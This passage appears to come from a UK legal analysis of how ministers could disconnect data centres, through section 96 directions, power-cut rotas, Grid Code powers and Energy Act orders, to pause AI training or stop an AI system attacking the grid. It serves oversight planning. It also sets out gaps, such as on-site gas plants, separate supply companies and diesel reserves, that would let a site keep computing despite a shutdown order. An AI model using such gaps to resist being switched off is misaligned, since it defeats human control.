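A legal challenge might come too late to prevent the disconnection. The owner could ask a judge within hours to suspend the direction, but the judge would be unlikely to agree if told that the grid was under attack. In a long precautionary disconnection, the owner would have time for a full hearing, and the minister's legal position would be weakest.

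### How far the minister's opinion stretches the power

The phrase "in the opinion of the Secretary of State" lets the minister decide whether an emergency threatens electricity supplies. The opinion must be genuine and have some basis, as Tameside shows. The phrase does not clearly apply to whether there is an "emergency" at all, so a court could examine that more closely, although judges would probably still give the minister's view some weight.

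"May be likely" is a low threshold. In *Re H (Minors)* (1996), a child protection case, the House of Lords took "likely" to mean a real possibility that could not sensibly be ignored, given the nature and gravity of the feared harm. The harm did not have to be more probable than not. The word "may" lowers the threshold further. If the possible harm were a national blackout, a small but real chance could be enough, and the minister would not need to quantify it.

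The two phrases together help a minister respond to an uncertain threat to electricity much more than to a certain threat of another kind. If the National Cyber Security Centre reported a one-in-ten chance that an AI system inside a network operator's computers would cause a blackout, a direction would probably be lawful. A direction would probably be unlawful if the Centre reported that the same system was certain to wipe the records of every bank in London without affecting the power supply.

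## Who can be directed, and how data centres get their power

Under section 96(6), the Secretary of State can direct "any licence holder and any person authorised by an exemption to generate or supply" electricity. The only other party the power covers is the provider of the smart meter service. Whether a minister can cut off a particular data centre therefore depends on who owns the wires and generators that feed it, and on whether those owners hold a licence, rely on an exemption or need neither.

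### Licence holders

Holders of any type of licence under section 6 of the Act can be directed. These licences now include one for code managers, companies that maintain the industry's rulebooks and do not control any switches on the network.

Ofgem's *All Electricity Licensees* (2026), a list dated 14 April that is not the formal register, includes the fourteen regional distribution companies and 27 independent ones, which run smaller networks inside the regional companies' areas. It also includes companies better known for other things, such as Esso Petroleum and Tesla Motors, which both have generation licences.

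If a data centre company took out a generation licence to sell surplus electricity, the minister could direct it as a licence holder. Because section 96 does not expressly confine directions to licensed activities, the minister might even try to order the company to switch off its servers. A developer could avoid this by putting the power plant in a separate company, since a licence binds only the company that holds it.

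### Exempt generators and suppliers

An exempt generator or supplier does not need a licence and so is not bound by licence conditions, but it must still obey a section 96 direction.

*The Electricity (Class Exemptions from the Requirement for a Licence) Order 2001* sets out the main classes of exemption. A small generator needs no licence if it provides no more than 10 MW from any one power station, or no more than 50 MW if the station's net capacity is below 100 MW. These limits exclude electricity that goes to a single consumer who uses all of it on the same site. A 300 MW gas plant could therefore send 290 MW to the data centre next door and 10 MW to the grid without a licence. Premises count as the same site if they adjoin each other or are separated only by a road, railway or watercourse.

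The exemptions for selling electricity are just as generous to large sites. A company that generates its own electricity can sell any amount to one consumer on the same site. It can also sell to consumers elsewhere over private wires, which are lines that no licensed distributor owns. Those sales are normally limited to 100 MW in total, but the limit does not apply to a single consumer who takes at least a third of the station's output.

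A company does not have to tell the department or Ofgem that it is relying on one of these classes, according to the UK government's *Electricity Generation, Distribution and Supply Licence Exemptions* (2017). Officials therefore have no complete list of exempt companies, but they must identify and consult a company before the minister can direct it.

### What counts as supply

Subsection 7 gives the words in section 96 the meanings they have in Part I of the Act. Under section 4, *Prohibition on unlicensed supply etc*, "supply" means supplying electricity to premises through a distribution system, or from a substation that a transmission system feeds. It does not include supplying a licence holder's own premises for its licensed activities.

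A distribution system consists wholly or mainly of low-voltage lines and equipment, and carries electricity to premises or to another distribution system. "Low voltage" covers more here than in ordinary speech because "high voltage" means above 132 kilovolts, with some variations, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In Scotland, for example, a 132-kilovolt line counts as high voltage.

A private cable between a power station and a neighbouring data centre can be a distribution system, because the definition does not depend on who owns the lines or whether the public can use them. A company that sells electricity over such a cable is normally a supplier.

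A developer that built its own line above 132 kilovolts, from a power station to a substation at the data centre, would probably be taking part in transmission. The 2001 order contains no class exemption for that, so the developer would need a licence or an individual exemption. The minister could direct the developer if it held a licence.

### Private distributors

The order exempts any company that distributes electricity only to non-domestic consumers, however much electricity it carries. Subsection 6 covers people with an exemption "to generate or supply" and does not mention distribution. On the ordinary meaning of those words, section 96 therefore does not cover a company that runs a private network for factories and data centres but neither generates nor sells electricity.

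This is probably an accident. Before the Utilities Act 2000 created a separate distribution licence, an exemption to supply electricity would usually have covered the wires as well. Nobody appears to have updated subsection 6 to match.

A minister could ask a court to read "supply" in its older, broader sense. In *Inco Europe Ltd v First Choice Distribution* (2000), the House of Lords held that judges can correct an obvious drafting mistake, but only if they are sure what Parliament meant and what it would have written instead. That would be difficult here because subsection 7 refers to the current definitions, which separate supply from distribution, and Parliament may have been content to leave private networks alone. A minister should assume that an exempt distributor could lawfully refuse.

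The gap matters less when the same company also sells the electricity it carries, because the minister could direct it as an exempt supplier. According to the law firm Freeths' *Behind the meter*, individual exemptions are rare and private networks most often look to the class exemptions. Whether a minister can direct a network company may therefore depend on the terms of its contracts with its customers.

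### Generating only for yourself

Section 4 requires permission to generate electricity only if the purpose is to supply premises, or to enable someone else to do so. A company whose turbines and servers are on the same premises and connected by its own cables arguably does not supply anyone. If so, it needs no exemption, and a minister could not direct it as a person "authorised by an exemption".

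However, the 2001 order defines a consumer as someone who receives a supply, "whether or not he is the same person" as the supplier, so its drafters evidently thought a company could supply itself. On that view, a data centre owner that generates its own electricity is both an exempt generator and an exempt supplier, and the minister can direct it.

A minister's order is only weak evidence of what an Act means, so the layout of the site probably matters more. The owner probably needs the exemption if the power plant is across the road from the data centre, because the plant's cables then carry electricity to separate premises, but probably not if everything is on one plot.

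The minister might also argue that the owner falls within the class of small generators whether or not it needs an exemption. But that class consists of people who do not provide more than a certain amount of power, which, read literally, includes a bakery with no generator. A court would be unlikely to accept that ministers can give section 96 directions to every bakery. The more sensible reading is that an exemption authorises only what the Act would otherwise prohibit.

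A company that sells electricity to its neighbour is easier to direct than one that burns the same gas and uses all the electricity itself.

### Data centre landlords

Many data centre companies rent space to other businesses and provide electricity as part of the deal. If a tenant occupies its own hall, the landlord may be supplying electricity to separate premises. The 2001 order exempts this resale, in any quantity, if the landlord buys the electricity from a licensed supplier. It also lets the landlord supply electricity from its own generators during a temporary interruption outside the landlord's control.

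The landlord would then be an exempt supplier, an exception to the rule that a minister cannot direct a data centre's owner. The minister could order the landlord to stop supplying one hall, including from its standby generators. This would be far more precise than disconnecting the whole building.

The argument weakens as the tenant's space gets smaller. A business that leases a hall probably occupies premises, but one that rents a rack in a shared room may not. A customer that pays for computing by the hour receives no electricity, because the data centre company uses it to run its own machines. An AI developer that runs its own chips in its own building is not reselling electricity either.

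These rules apply differently to five ways of powering a data centre. In each case the minister would still need one of the two permitted purposes to give a direction.

### A site on a regional distribution network

The minister would direct the licensed distributor whose switches feed the site. This will usually be one of the fourteen regional companies, but it could be an independent one. In that case the minister could order the independent company to disconnect the data centre, or order the regional company to disconnect the whole independent network, which would also cut off its other customers.

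Directing the electricity supplier instead would achieve little. The supplier could stop selling, but it has no switches to cut the power, so electricity would keep flowing while the owner looked for another supplier.

The minister's power to give directions ends at the edge of the site, and the owner's standby generators are inside it. If the owner has no tenants that count as separate premises, there is probably no one the minister can direct about those generators.

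### A site connected directly to the transmission system

The minister would direct two licence holders. The transmission company would have to open the circuit breakers that feed the site, and NESO would have to plan the disconnection and not allow the circuit back into service.

Section 96 also covers the company selling electricity to the site. The *Energy Act 2004* extended the definition of supply to include electricity that reaches a customer from a transmission substation without passing through a distribution system, a change fully in force since April 2010. This could matter if the seller is exempt and owns generators nearby.

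Some very large customers own their substations. The transmission company could still cut the incoming lines, but everything behind them would belong to the customer. If the substation also fed neighbouring businesses, the minister could not direct the customer to cut off its own building and keep the neighbours connected, unless the customer held a licence or sold them electricity.

### A site on a private network: Teesworks

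Teesworks is a large development on former steelworks land by the River Tees in north-east England. According to Teesworks' *New Joint Venture To Develop Largest Private Wire Network In UK* (2024), Steel River Power will build, own and operate the site's electricity network and deliver power to businesses there. The company plans to invest more than £100 million in expanding the existing private network.

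Steel River Power is not on Ofgem's April list, so it presumably relies on an exemption. If it buys electricity and resells it, it is an exempt supplier and the minister can direct it. The minister cannot direct it if it only carries electricity that its customers buy from licensed suppliers, because it is then an exempt distributor. Ofgem can require an exempt distributor to provide information, which would help officials find out what is connected, but it cannot use that power to order a disconnection.

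Companies House's *Steel River Power Limited* lists two companies with significant control. One is North West Electricity Networks (UK), which holds between a quarter and a half of the votes and shares an address with Electricity North West, a licensed distributor. Electricity North West itself holds the licence, so a direction to it would not bind Steel River Power.

If Steel River Power turned out to be only a distributor, the minister would have to act through the transmission network. National Grid's *Tees Dock substation* describes plans for a new substation on the estate, which would supply a proposed battery and a proposed private network serving a new data centre. The minister could direct the transmission company and NESO to disconnect the private network at that substation. Any other businesses on the network would also lose power, unless Steel River Power could supply them another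 way. If it could, it could also reconnect the data centre, and the minister could not forbid it to do so.

The minister could direct the battery's operator not to discharge into the private network. Under section 4, generating electricity includes releasing stored electricity, so a battery company that sells its output needs a generation licence or an exemption. The same would apply to any power station selling electricity to businesses on the estate.

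### A site beside a power station: Drax

Drax plans a data centre next to its power station near Selby in North Yorkshire. The first phase, of up to 100 MW, would use the existing connection, and later phases would take electricity from the station. Drax Power Ltd has a generation licence, so the minister could direct it without working out whether an exemption applied.

In the first phase, the minister could in principle direct either Drax Power or the transmission company. If the data centre shared the power station's connection, cutting that connection could stop one of Britain's largest power stations from sending electricity to the grid. If Drax Power owns the switches that feed the data centre, directing it to open only those would be better.

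In the later phases, the minister would direct Drax Power not to supply the data centre. During a shortage this could be more useful than disconnecting an ordinary customer, because the station could send the electricity to the grid instead, as long as the connection had room for it. If the data centre could draw the same amount back through the grid connection, the minister would also need to direct the transmission company or NESO to prevent this.

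Drax could put the data centre's supply in a separate company. If that company sold electricity, it would still need a supply licence or an exemption, so the minister could direct it. If it only owned the cable, it might be an exempt distributor that the minister could not direct, but the minister could still stop the electricity at the power station.

The power to give directions does not extend to a data centre's own generators. A direction could not require Drax Power to switch off equipment that belongs to someone else.

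### A site with its own gas-fired plant

A gas plant that runs all the time is harder to deal with than standby generation because it does not depend on diesel deliveries. Disconnecting the site from the grid might not affect its computing.

Whether the minister could use section 96 to stop a data centre's power plant depends mainly on who owns the plant. If an energy company generates the electricity and sells it to the data centre, it is a generator with a licence or an exemption, and the minister could direct it to stop. If the data centre's owner runs the plant on its own premises for its own use, it may need neither, and the minister may have nobody to direct. A developer that wanted to stay outside section 96 could choose its contracts accordingly.

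The direction would also be harder to justify. Switching off a site that takes nothing from the grid saves no electricity for anyone else during a shortage. It might save gas for power stations, but the minister would need evidence that the gas could reach them and that they were short of it. The minister would still have a good reason to act if an AI system were attacking the grid from the site.

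The licensing system cannot show how many data centres plan to generate their own electricity from gas. Exempt companies do not have to notify anyone, and Ofgem's list names licensed companies but not their customers. Requests for gas connections and applications for emissions permits would be better evidence, though both would include projects that never go ahead.

### Whether ministers can cut off the gas

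If the minister cannot direct the plant's owner, the alternative is to stop its gas supply, but the Gas Act 1986, which governs the licensing of companies that transport and sell gas, does not appear to contain an equivalent of section 96. The minister also could not direct National Gas, which owns the high-pressure pipelines, as a licence holder under section 96, because it is not on Ofgem's list of electricity licensees.

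Some gas sellers, including British Gas Trading and TotalEnergies Gas & Power, also hold electricity supply licences. The minister could try to direct one of them, as an electricity licence holder, to stop selling gas to the site. But subsection 3 overrides only duties under the Electricity Act, so the company would still have to comply with gas law. The gas would also keep flowing, because the seller does not control the pipeline.

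Safety regulations from 1996 provide for a network emergency co-ordinator, a role National Gas performs. In a gas emergency, the co-ordinator can direct other gas companies, and large users can lose their supply as a result. Its job is to keep enough pressure in the pipes, so a minister could not rely on it to cut off a data centre for other reasons.

Section 34 of the Electricity Act comes closest to a power over the plant itself, because it covers larger power stations whether or not the operator has a licence. But it is a power for managing fuel and does not extend to an AI system that threatens the grid. The Energy Act 1976 is broader. It lets ministers restrict the use of gas as well as its supply, which gives them power over a data centre as a customer.

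## Cutting off a data centre in practice

The only detailed public plan for cutting off electricity under section 96 is the Electricity Supply Emergency Code (ESEC), which disconnects customers in turn and reconnects them after about three hours. A minister who wanted to stop the computers in one building would more likely order the network operator to open the switches on the circuits that feed it and leave them open. In both cases the computers may keep running, because most data centres have batteries and diesel generators.

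### The ESEC rota

The UK Government issued the current version of ESEC in April 2026, after a review that began in 2023. Its 18 load blocks are lettered A to U, omitting F, I and O, and customers can find their block's letter on their electricity bill, according to Ofgem (2026). Each block covers about 5% of a network's demand, so together they cover 90%, which leaves up to 10% for Protected Sites.

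A large data centre can distort this arrangement. If the fourteen regional networks had shared February's 45 GW peak equally, each would have carried about 3.2 GW, and a load block would have been about 160 MW. A data centre drawing 100 MW would take up more than half of that block.

The level of the cuts is the number of blocks that are off at the same time. At level 3, operators disconnect three blocks, which reduces demand by about 15%. The Secretary of State decides the level and length of the cuts on advice from NESO and an industry emergency team, and confirms later changes by amending the direction.

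The UK Government expects most shortages to affect only the morning and evening peaks. In that case, the operators cut blocks in alphabetical order, and in the next shortage they start with the block after the last one cut. If they cut three blocks for one period every evening, a data centre without protection would lose power for three hours every six days.

A separate schedule covers shortages that last all day. It divides the day into eight three-hour periods, starting at 00:30, or 56 a week. At level 3, each block is off for an average of three periods in every 18, which is just over nine cuts, or 28 hours, a week. At level 9, half the blocks would be off at any time, and each would be off for an average of 84 hours a week.

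The number of hours a site loses each week depends on its block letter. In the published order for level 3, blocks A and L lose 24 hours a week, while E and Q lose 33. The schedule also bunches the cuts. Block A is off three times on Monday (from 00:30, 06:30 and 12:30), once on Tuesday evening, three times on Wednesday and once early on Sunday, and has power from Thursday to Saturday. Engineers at a block A site without generators would have only three hours between Monday's cuts to restart their machines.

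### From the decision to the first cut

ESEC sets a daily timetable. By 14:00, NESO advises the emergency team at DESNZ which rota it thinks is necessary for the 24 hours from 00:30. The team confirms an indicative plan by 15:00. NESO then tries to reduce the number of cuts, and by 17:30 it sends network operators detailed switching schedules, which they must treat as instructions. The public can see the plans on a website about power cuts.

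The operators stagger the switching so that demand does not jump faster than power stations can follow. In the worst case, where nine blocks go off as nine others come back, the changeover can take an hour. Some customers would therefore be without electricity for almost four hours.

Network operators must be ready to start the rota as soon as possible, and at most 24 hours after the Secretary of State decides to use ESEC. If the minister decides at 10:00 on a Monday, the first blocks could go off at 00:30 on Tuesday, but an operator that needed the full 24 hours would not be ready until 10:00 that day. This is quick enough for a forecast shortage, but far too slow for a cyberattack on the grid.

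The rota is also meant to cover customers that take electricity directly from the transmission system, as the largest data centres do. ESEC says its procedures apply equally to them, as far as reasonably practicable. But it describes load blocks as divisions of distribution networks and does not explain how a transmission-connected site is assigned a block letter. NESO and the transmission company would have to settle that, preferably before a shortage.

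### A quicker rota without a minister

Since 13 August 2026, NESO has been able to start a similar rota itself under the Grid Code, the technical rulebook for companies that use the transmission system. Ofgem approved the change because NESO's older tools for sudden shortages cut off the same groups of customers every time.

The new Demand Control Rotation Protocol uses ESEC's load blocks and its three-hour cycle. NESO can use it only with at least eight hours' warning of a shortfall, because network operators have to rearrange their circuits first. They must have eight blocks ready to disconnect within eight hours and 14 within 24 hours, or as soon as reasonably practicable after that. The other four blocks, about 20% of demand, stay in reserve for emergencies that happen without warning. If the shortage continues, the government can take over under ESEC and keep the same blocks.

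Unlike ESEC, the protocol does not cover customers connected directly to the transmission system, according to NESO's *Final Modification Report GC0176* (2026). The industry group that worked on it left open the possibility of adding them later. For now, a 300 MW data centre on the transmission system could keep its supply while nearby homes lost power in turn, unless the minister used ESEC or NESO disconnected the site under its other powers.

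### Protected Sites

ESEC puts Protected Sites in four tiers: energy infrastructure; major hospitals; other services that matter to public health, essential services or national security; and heavy industries whose equipment would be damaged by repeated cuts. Data centres that are "vital to the operation of Essential Services" are in the third, called Tier 2. ESEC does not define "Essential Services", but a data centre that runs ambulance dispatch or bank payments would be a likely candidate.

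The owner of a data centre has to apply for it to be listed, with a letter of support from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The network operator also has to agree that the site meets further conditions, including that it has its own circuit or shares one with so few other customers that keeping them connected makes little difference. DESNZ can settle disputes and order the network operator to list a site.

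The condition about standby generation excludes most commercial data centres. An applicant must show that it has no generators and cannot install any, or that it cannot maintain its essential service on generators alone. A data centre whose diesel generators can power the whole building therefore does not normally qualify. This makes sense in a shortage, but it means the government's plan encourages data centres to install the equipment that would defeat an attempt to switch them off.

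An AI developer might apply under Tier 3, which covers continuous industrial operations that would take more than 12 hours to return to service. A large training run might meet that test, but ESEC names only energy-intensive industries such as glass, paper and steel. The developer could ask for an exception by showing that losing its supply would have a significant impact, but lost time on a commercial model would be a weak case compared with a water company's. A 100 MW site would also use almost a third of the 10% allowance on an average network.

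A Protected Site must cut its consumption to what its critical function needs, as far as reasonably practicable. For example, if a 100 MW data centre were protected because it used 20 MW for hospital records, and it used the other 80 MW to train AI models, its owner should shut down the training halls for as long as the cuts continued. Sites of national or regional significance are exempt from this duty if they cannot reduce consumption without interrupting their service, but they have to agree this with DESNZ when they apply. A Protected Site must also keep records of its consumption, which DESNZ can ask to see.

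The network operator cannot easily enforce this duty from outside. It can see that the site is still drawing 100 MW, but it cannot turn off the training halls alone unless they have separate circuits. ESEC sets no fine for a site that ignores the duty.

Network operators only have to use reasonable endeavours to keep Protected Sites connected. If there is not enough electricity even for those sites, operators should give priority to saving lives and preventing disasters. Protection applies only during an electricity shortage, so it would not prevent the minister from disconnecting a Protected Site to stop a cyberattack on the grid.

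### Opening one site's circuit

A rota of power cuts would be a clumsy way to stop AI computing. At level 3 it would leave the data centre connected for five-sixths of the week and cut off millions of people who had nothing to do with the problem. An order to disconnect only the data centre would avoid both difficulties if the site has its own circuit.

ESEC uses the term "discrete feeder" for a high-voltage circuit that connects a single site to the network operator's system and that the operator can keep live while switching off neighbouring sites. The UK Government uses the term to decide which sites it can protect. An operator that can leave one site on while the rest are off can usually also turn that site off while the rest stay on.

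Large data centres generally have their own dedicated circuits, because an ordinary local circuit carries only a few megawatts. Most have at least two, often from different substations, so that a single fault does not interrupt the supply. The network operator has to open all of them to cut off the site.

A small data centre in a business district may share its circuit with offices, shops and flats, and opening that circuit would cut them all off. To disconnect only the data centre, the network operator could send engineers to open a switch at the building's own connection, or first move the neighbours to another circuit, but either could take hours. Such a site is unlikely to hold enough chips to train the most capable models, so the sites that are hard to disconnect separately are mostly the less important ones.

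The worst option would be to switch off a whole substation. A large one, such as North Hyde in west London, supplies tens of thousands of customers, including critical national infrastructure, according to the UK Government's *NESO’s North Hyde report*. A minister might consider this if hackers controlled the switches further down the network, but it would be hard to justify otherwise.

The switching is quick where the site has its own circuits. National Grid ESO's *The Serviced Grid Code* (2023) already requires network operators to be able to start disconnecting up to 20% of their demand within two minutes of an instruction and finish within five. They do this from control rooms, using switches chosen in advance. Disconnecting a data centre should take a similar time if the control room can operate the site's switches remotely and staff know which ones they are. Consulting the company,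 drafting the direction and delivering it would probably take longer.

Larger sites can take longer to disconnect. Losing a 100 MW customer would reduce demand at the February peak by about 0.2%, which the grid should absorb easily. Losing a 1,500 MW site at once would be a much bigger shock, and NESO might ask to disconnect it in stages. A direction with a deadline of two or three hours would allow for this, whereas an order to disconnect immediately might itself cause an electricity emergency.

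### What NESO can do without a direction

NESO does not need the minister's permission to disconnect customers when there is too little generation, equipment fails or lines overload. Operating Code 6 of the Grid Code allows it to reduce demand in these cases. This description follows the 2023 text, in which National Grid ESO set out the powers that NESO has since inherited.

For sites on a distribution network, NESO tells the network operator how much demand to disconnect, and the operator normally chooses which customers lose power. NESO can also demand an emergency disconnection within 30 minutes at particular grid supply points, where a distribution network takes electricity from the transmission system. One grid supply point can feed a whole town, so this method is not precise enough to single out a data centre.

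NESO must be able to disconnect any or all transmission-connected sites, and it may do so itself as part of a general reduction in demand. These customers must also fit equipment that disconnects them automatically if the grid's frequency falls too far, a sign that generation has dropped below demand. So although the new rota spares a very large data centre, the site could still lose its supply sooner than its neighbours in a sudden emergency.

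These powers exist to keep the grid working. When NESO reduces demand, it must not unduly discriminate against any customer or group of customers connected directly to the transmission system. It could disconnect a large data centre because a line was overloading, but it could not use the overload as a pretext for pausing a training run.

Operating Code 6 may not suit a cyberattack from a data centre, because it deals with reducing demand and the attacker's demand may not be the problem. NESO's *The Grid Code* (2026) also has a general clause for unforeseen circumstances, which NESO could use instead. The clause requires NESO to consult the affected companies, and NESO decides what to do if they cannot agree in the time available. Companies bound by the Code must then follow NESO's instructions, within the technical limits of their equipment. In principle, NESO could use this clause to tell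 a network operator to disconnect the site before the minister had finished consulting. The operator might still hesitate, because the clause, unlike a section 96 direction, does not expressly release it from its statutory duty to its customer.

A direction also takes precedence over the Grid Code. Normally, once NESO tells a network operator to restore supplies after a cut, the operator has to start within two minutes. The Code's General Conditions state that a section 96 direction can suspend its provisions, so an operator ordered to keep a data centre disconnected could do so while restoring everyone else's supply.

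If the minister instead gave NESO a national-security direction under its licence, other companies would not breach the Grid Code where NESO's actions prevented them from complying. NESO would have to warn the Secretary of State if it expected this to happen. A network operator would still owe its other duties to the data centre.

### Batteries and diesel

When the circuit opens, a typical data centre switches to batteries. They usually last a few minutes, which is long enough for diesel generators to start and take over. Users notice nothing if this works. Generators sometimes fail to start, so operators test them regularly and install spares.

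The backup generators have to supply the cooling equipment as well as the chips. A hall full of AI chips can overheat within minutes if the pumps and fans stop while the computers still have power.

A data centre's owner needs standby generation only for the computing they consider worth protecting. A company that rents computing to banks will normally want enough for everything. A developer that uses a building only for training AI models may decide to leave some halls without generators, since engineers can restart a training run from a saved copy. These halls would be the easiest to stop, and might also be the ones a minister most wanted to stop.

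Many data centres keep enough diesel on site to run at full load for one to three days. A litre of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, and a large engine turns roughly 40% of it into electricity, so each litre yields about 4 kilowatt-hours. A site using 100 MW needs 100,000 kilowatt-hours every hour, so it would burn about 25,000 litres of diesel an hour, or 600,000 litres a day.

Two days' supply of diesel would be 1.2 million litres. After that, the site would need 17 road tanker deliveries a day, at about 36,000 litres each. An owner with good fuel contracts might manage this for a while if only one data centre had lost power. During a national blackout, hospitals, water companies and telephone networks would need the same diesel, and the government would have good reason to send it to them first.

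The rota would be much less demanding. The site would use 75,000 litres in each three-hour cut and, at level 3, an average of 700,000 litres a week, or about 20 tankers. A well-equipped data centre could probably keep computing through months of this. The rota would still serve its purpose, which is to take the site's demand off the grid for three hours at a time.

Environmental permits also limit how long a data centre can run on its backup generators. Generators that can produce 100 MW of electricity burn fuel at a rate of about 250 MW, well above the 50 MW at which an operator in England needs a permit from the Environment Agency for a large combustion plant. Permits for data centres commonly allow around 500 hours of emergency running a year, and much less for testing. Those 500 hours would cover just under three weeks of continuous running, or nearly 18 weeks on the level 3 rota.

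Most sites would therefore run out of fuel long before they used up their permitted hours. The permit would matter if the owner arranged steady deliveries, but it would not physically stop the engines. The regulator could prosecute an owner that exceeded the permitted hours, or could decide not to enforce the limit if essential services depended on the site.

The minister probably cannot direct anyone about the generators unless the owner supplies electricity to tenants. Stopping diesel deliveries would need other powers, such as those over fuel in the Energy Act 1976.

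### How long the computing would last

A data centre with no generators would stop within minutes of losing its grid supply, when its batteries ran out. Its staff might have just enough time to shut the machines down in an orderly way.

A site drawing 100 MW when its grid supply was cut would use up 1.2 million litres of fuel in two days, then stop if no more arrived. If the site was only partly in use and drawing 60 MW, it could run for 80 hours on the same fuel.

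The owner can also make the fuel last longer by switching off some of the machines. If the owner of the 100 MW site kept only 25 MW running, the same tanks would last eight days. The network operator would have no say in which machines stayed on. An owner determined to finish a training run could shut down everything else in the building, as long as the run fitted within the remaining power. The minister's direction might then cut off hospital records and payment systems while the training run that prompted it continued for more than a week.

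With regular tanker deliveries, a data centre could keep computing for weeks, limited by the supply of diesel and its permit rather than the size of its tanks. A site with its own gas plant might never have to stop.

These delays matter less for a precautionary pause than for an attack. Waiting two more days for the tanks to empty might be acceptable if ministers had already worried about a training run for months, but two days would be far too long if an AI system were opening circuit breakers across the country. In that case the minister would need the owner to shut the computers down, which the owner would probably be willing to do long before the diesel ran out.

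## Powers aimed at the users of electricity and at data centres themselves

A section 96 direction binds the companies that deliver electricity, so a data centre's owner remains free to start its own generators. The Energy Act 1976 lets ministers restrict how people use fuel and electricity, so it can bind the owner. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still before Parliament at the start of December 2026, would put most data centres under cyber-security rules. Some MPs and peers also tried to add a power to the Bill to shut data centres down.

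### Orders under the Energy Act 1976

Section 1 of the Energy Act 1976 lets the Secretary of State make orders, a form of secondary legislation, to regulate or prohibit the production, supply, acquisition or use of electricity, natural gas, oil products and other fuels. Because the power covers "use", an order can bind a data centre as a customer, whether or not its owner has a licence or an exemption. An order can also cover the diesel in the owner's tanks and the gas in its turbines, which section 96 of the Electricity Act 1989 may not cover.

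In normal times ministers can use section 1 only for limited purposes, chiefly to conserve energy. A 1974 order still limits the heating of most non-domestic buildings, now to 19°C, and a similar order could limit the electricity that data centres use for cooling. Ministers might also try to ban large training runs as a waste of energy. If their real worry was the AI system, a court would probably quash the order, as it would a section 96 direction given for the wrong purpose.

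Ministers need an Order in Council to use the powers in full. Section 3(1)(a) allows one when Britain has to meet international obligations during a fuel shortage. In a domestic crisis the government would rely on section 3(1)(b), which requires "an actual or threatened emergency affecting fuel or electricity supplies". The emergency must exist or be imminent in the United Kingdom and must require the government to have temporary, exceptional powers over energy.

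The test in section 3(1)(b) is stricter than the one in section 96 in two ways. A section 96 direction need only be "requisite or expedient", and it can deal with an emergency that "may occur", even if it is not imminent. But section 3(1)(b) also covers fuel, so a diesel shortage would be enough even if the electricity supply were unaffected.

The procedure can be quick. In September 2000, when protesters blockaded oil refineries and depots, the government obtained an Order in Council under the Act within days. An Order in Council lapses unless both Houses of Parliament later approve it. Ministers would also have to publish any order restricting data centres, whereas they can keep a section 96 direction secret.

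### Restricting industry and commerce

Once an Order in Council is in force, ministers can tell businesses when they may use electricity, how much they may use, or for what purpose. In a long shortage they would probably do this before resorting to rota disconnections, because factories and offices can plan around a known limit.

The order could, for example, require every data centre that normally draws more than 20 MW to halve its consumption. Officials could check compliance from the meter, and the owner would choose which machines to switch off. A site that hosts both hospital records and AI training could then keep the records available, whereas a network operator opening a switch would cut power to both.

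An order banning the use of electricity "to train AI models" would be much harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to go inside and examine the computers or the company's records. They would have the same difficulty with a site that generated its own electricity, because the network operator's meter would not record that consumption.

Breaking an order is an offence, so the owner of a data centre would risk prosecution for running it on diesel in breach of an order.

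The Energy Act does not widen the range of emergencies much. An attack on the grid by an AI system would qualify as an emergency, but an attack only on hospitals or banks normally would not, for the same reason that it falls outside section 96. Ministers also could not obtain an Order in Council because of a real fuel shortage and then use it to halt an unrelated AI project, though they could lawfully restrict the project's diesel if that helped to save diesel.

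### The three-day week

The precedent for restricting business use of electricity across the country is the three-day week of 1974. Coal miners began an overtime ban in November 1973, shortly after Arab oil producers cut their exports, and coal stocks at power stations fell. The government declared a state of emergency on 13 November under the Emergency Powers Act 1920. The Fuel and Electricity (Control) Act 1973 became law on 6 December, and a week later the prime minister, Edward Heath, announced the three-day week, which ministers imposed by orders under the new Act. The Energy Act 1976 later replaced the 1973 Act with lasting powers of the same kind.

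From 1 January 1974, most industrial and commercial firms could use electricity on only three consecutive days a week, and could not work longer hours on those days to catch up. Exemptions included hospitals, food shops and newspapers. Firms whose processes had to run continuously could work all week, but on about 65% of their normal electricity. The restrictions ended on 7 March, just after Heath lost a general election.

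The government made it unlawful for firms to use electricity outside their allotted days and relied mostly on them to obey, so it did not have to cut off their supply. Many firms kept their staff busy on days without power by working by candlelight or doing work that needed no machines.

The same rules would affect a data centre more because it cannot keep working without electricity. A training run that needs 30 days of continuous computing would take ten weeks if the data centre could run only three days a week. It would take about 46 days if the data centre counted as a continuous process and its speed fell in proportion to its electricity. Either limit would delay the model, but the owner could still finish it. To stop the run, ministers would need an outright ban, and they would have to explain why a shortage justified treating one kind of computing so much more severely than other industries.

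Judging by the 1974 exemptions, ministers making a modern order would probably protect data centres that support hospitals and payments, as ESEC does, and AI companies would ask for the continuous-process allowance.

### Data centres in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Since 2018, the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations have required operators of essential services, such as water and energy companies, to protect their computer systems. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend the rules to data centres. The government introduced it in the Commons on 12 November 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025).

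A data centre would come within the rules if its rated IT load was at least 1 MW, or at least 10 MW if it served only its owner's business. Rated IT load is the power that a building can provide to its computers, excluding cooling, so it differs from both the capacity of the grid connection and the power the site is drawing. Any building large enough to train the most capable AI models would be well above both thresholds.

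Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise data centres. Operators would have to manage cyber risks and report serious attacks within 24 hours, or face fines. These duties are meant to keep services secure and running, and Ofcom would not decide whether a customer's AI model was safe.

Part 4 of the Bill comes closer to a shutdown power. As introduced, it would let the Secretary of State direct a regulated company when a cyber-attack on its systems, or the threat of one, put national security at risk. The direction would have to be necessary and proportionate. At the Bill's launch, the government said it could, for example, require a company to step up its monitoring or isolate high-risk systems. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to £17 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

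Part 4 would give ministers the national-security ground that section 96 lacks, and a way to direct data centre operators. If hackers had taken over a data centre's control systems, the minister could probably tell the operator to isolate them, even if that meant interrupting customers. It is much less clear that Part 4 would cover an AI system attacking hospitals from a data centre whose own systems were secure. The minister might then have to direct the hospitals, which are also regulated, to disconnect from the attacker. Part 4 would not help with a worrying training run on uncompromised machines, because nobody's systems would be under attack.

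### Whether the Bill has become law

The Bill had not become law by 1 December 2026, when a 10 Downing Street release, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, said the government "will pass" it. Ministers were still planning an amendment that would commit them to reviewing whether government services should come under the rules.

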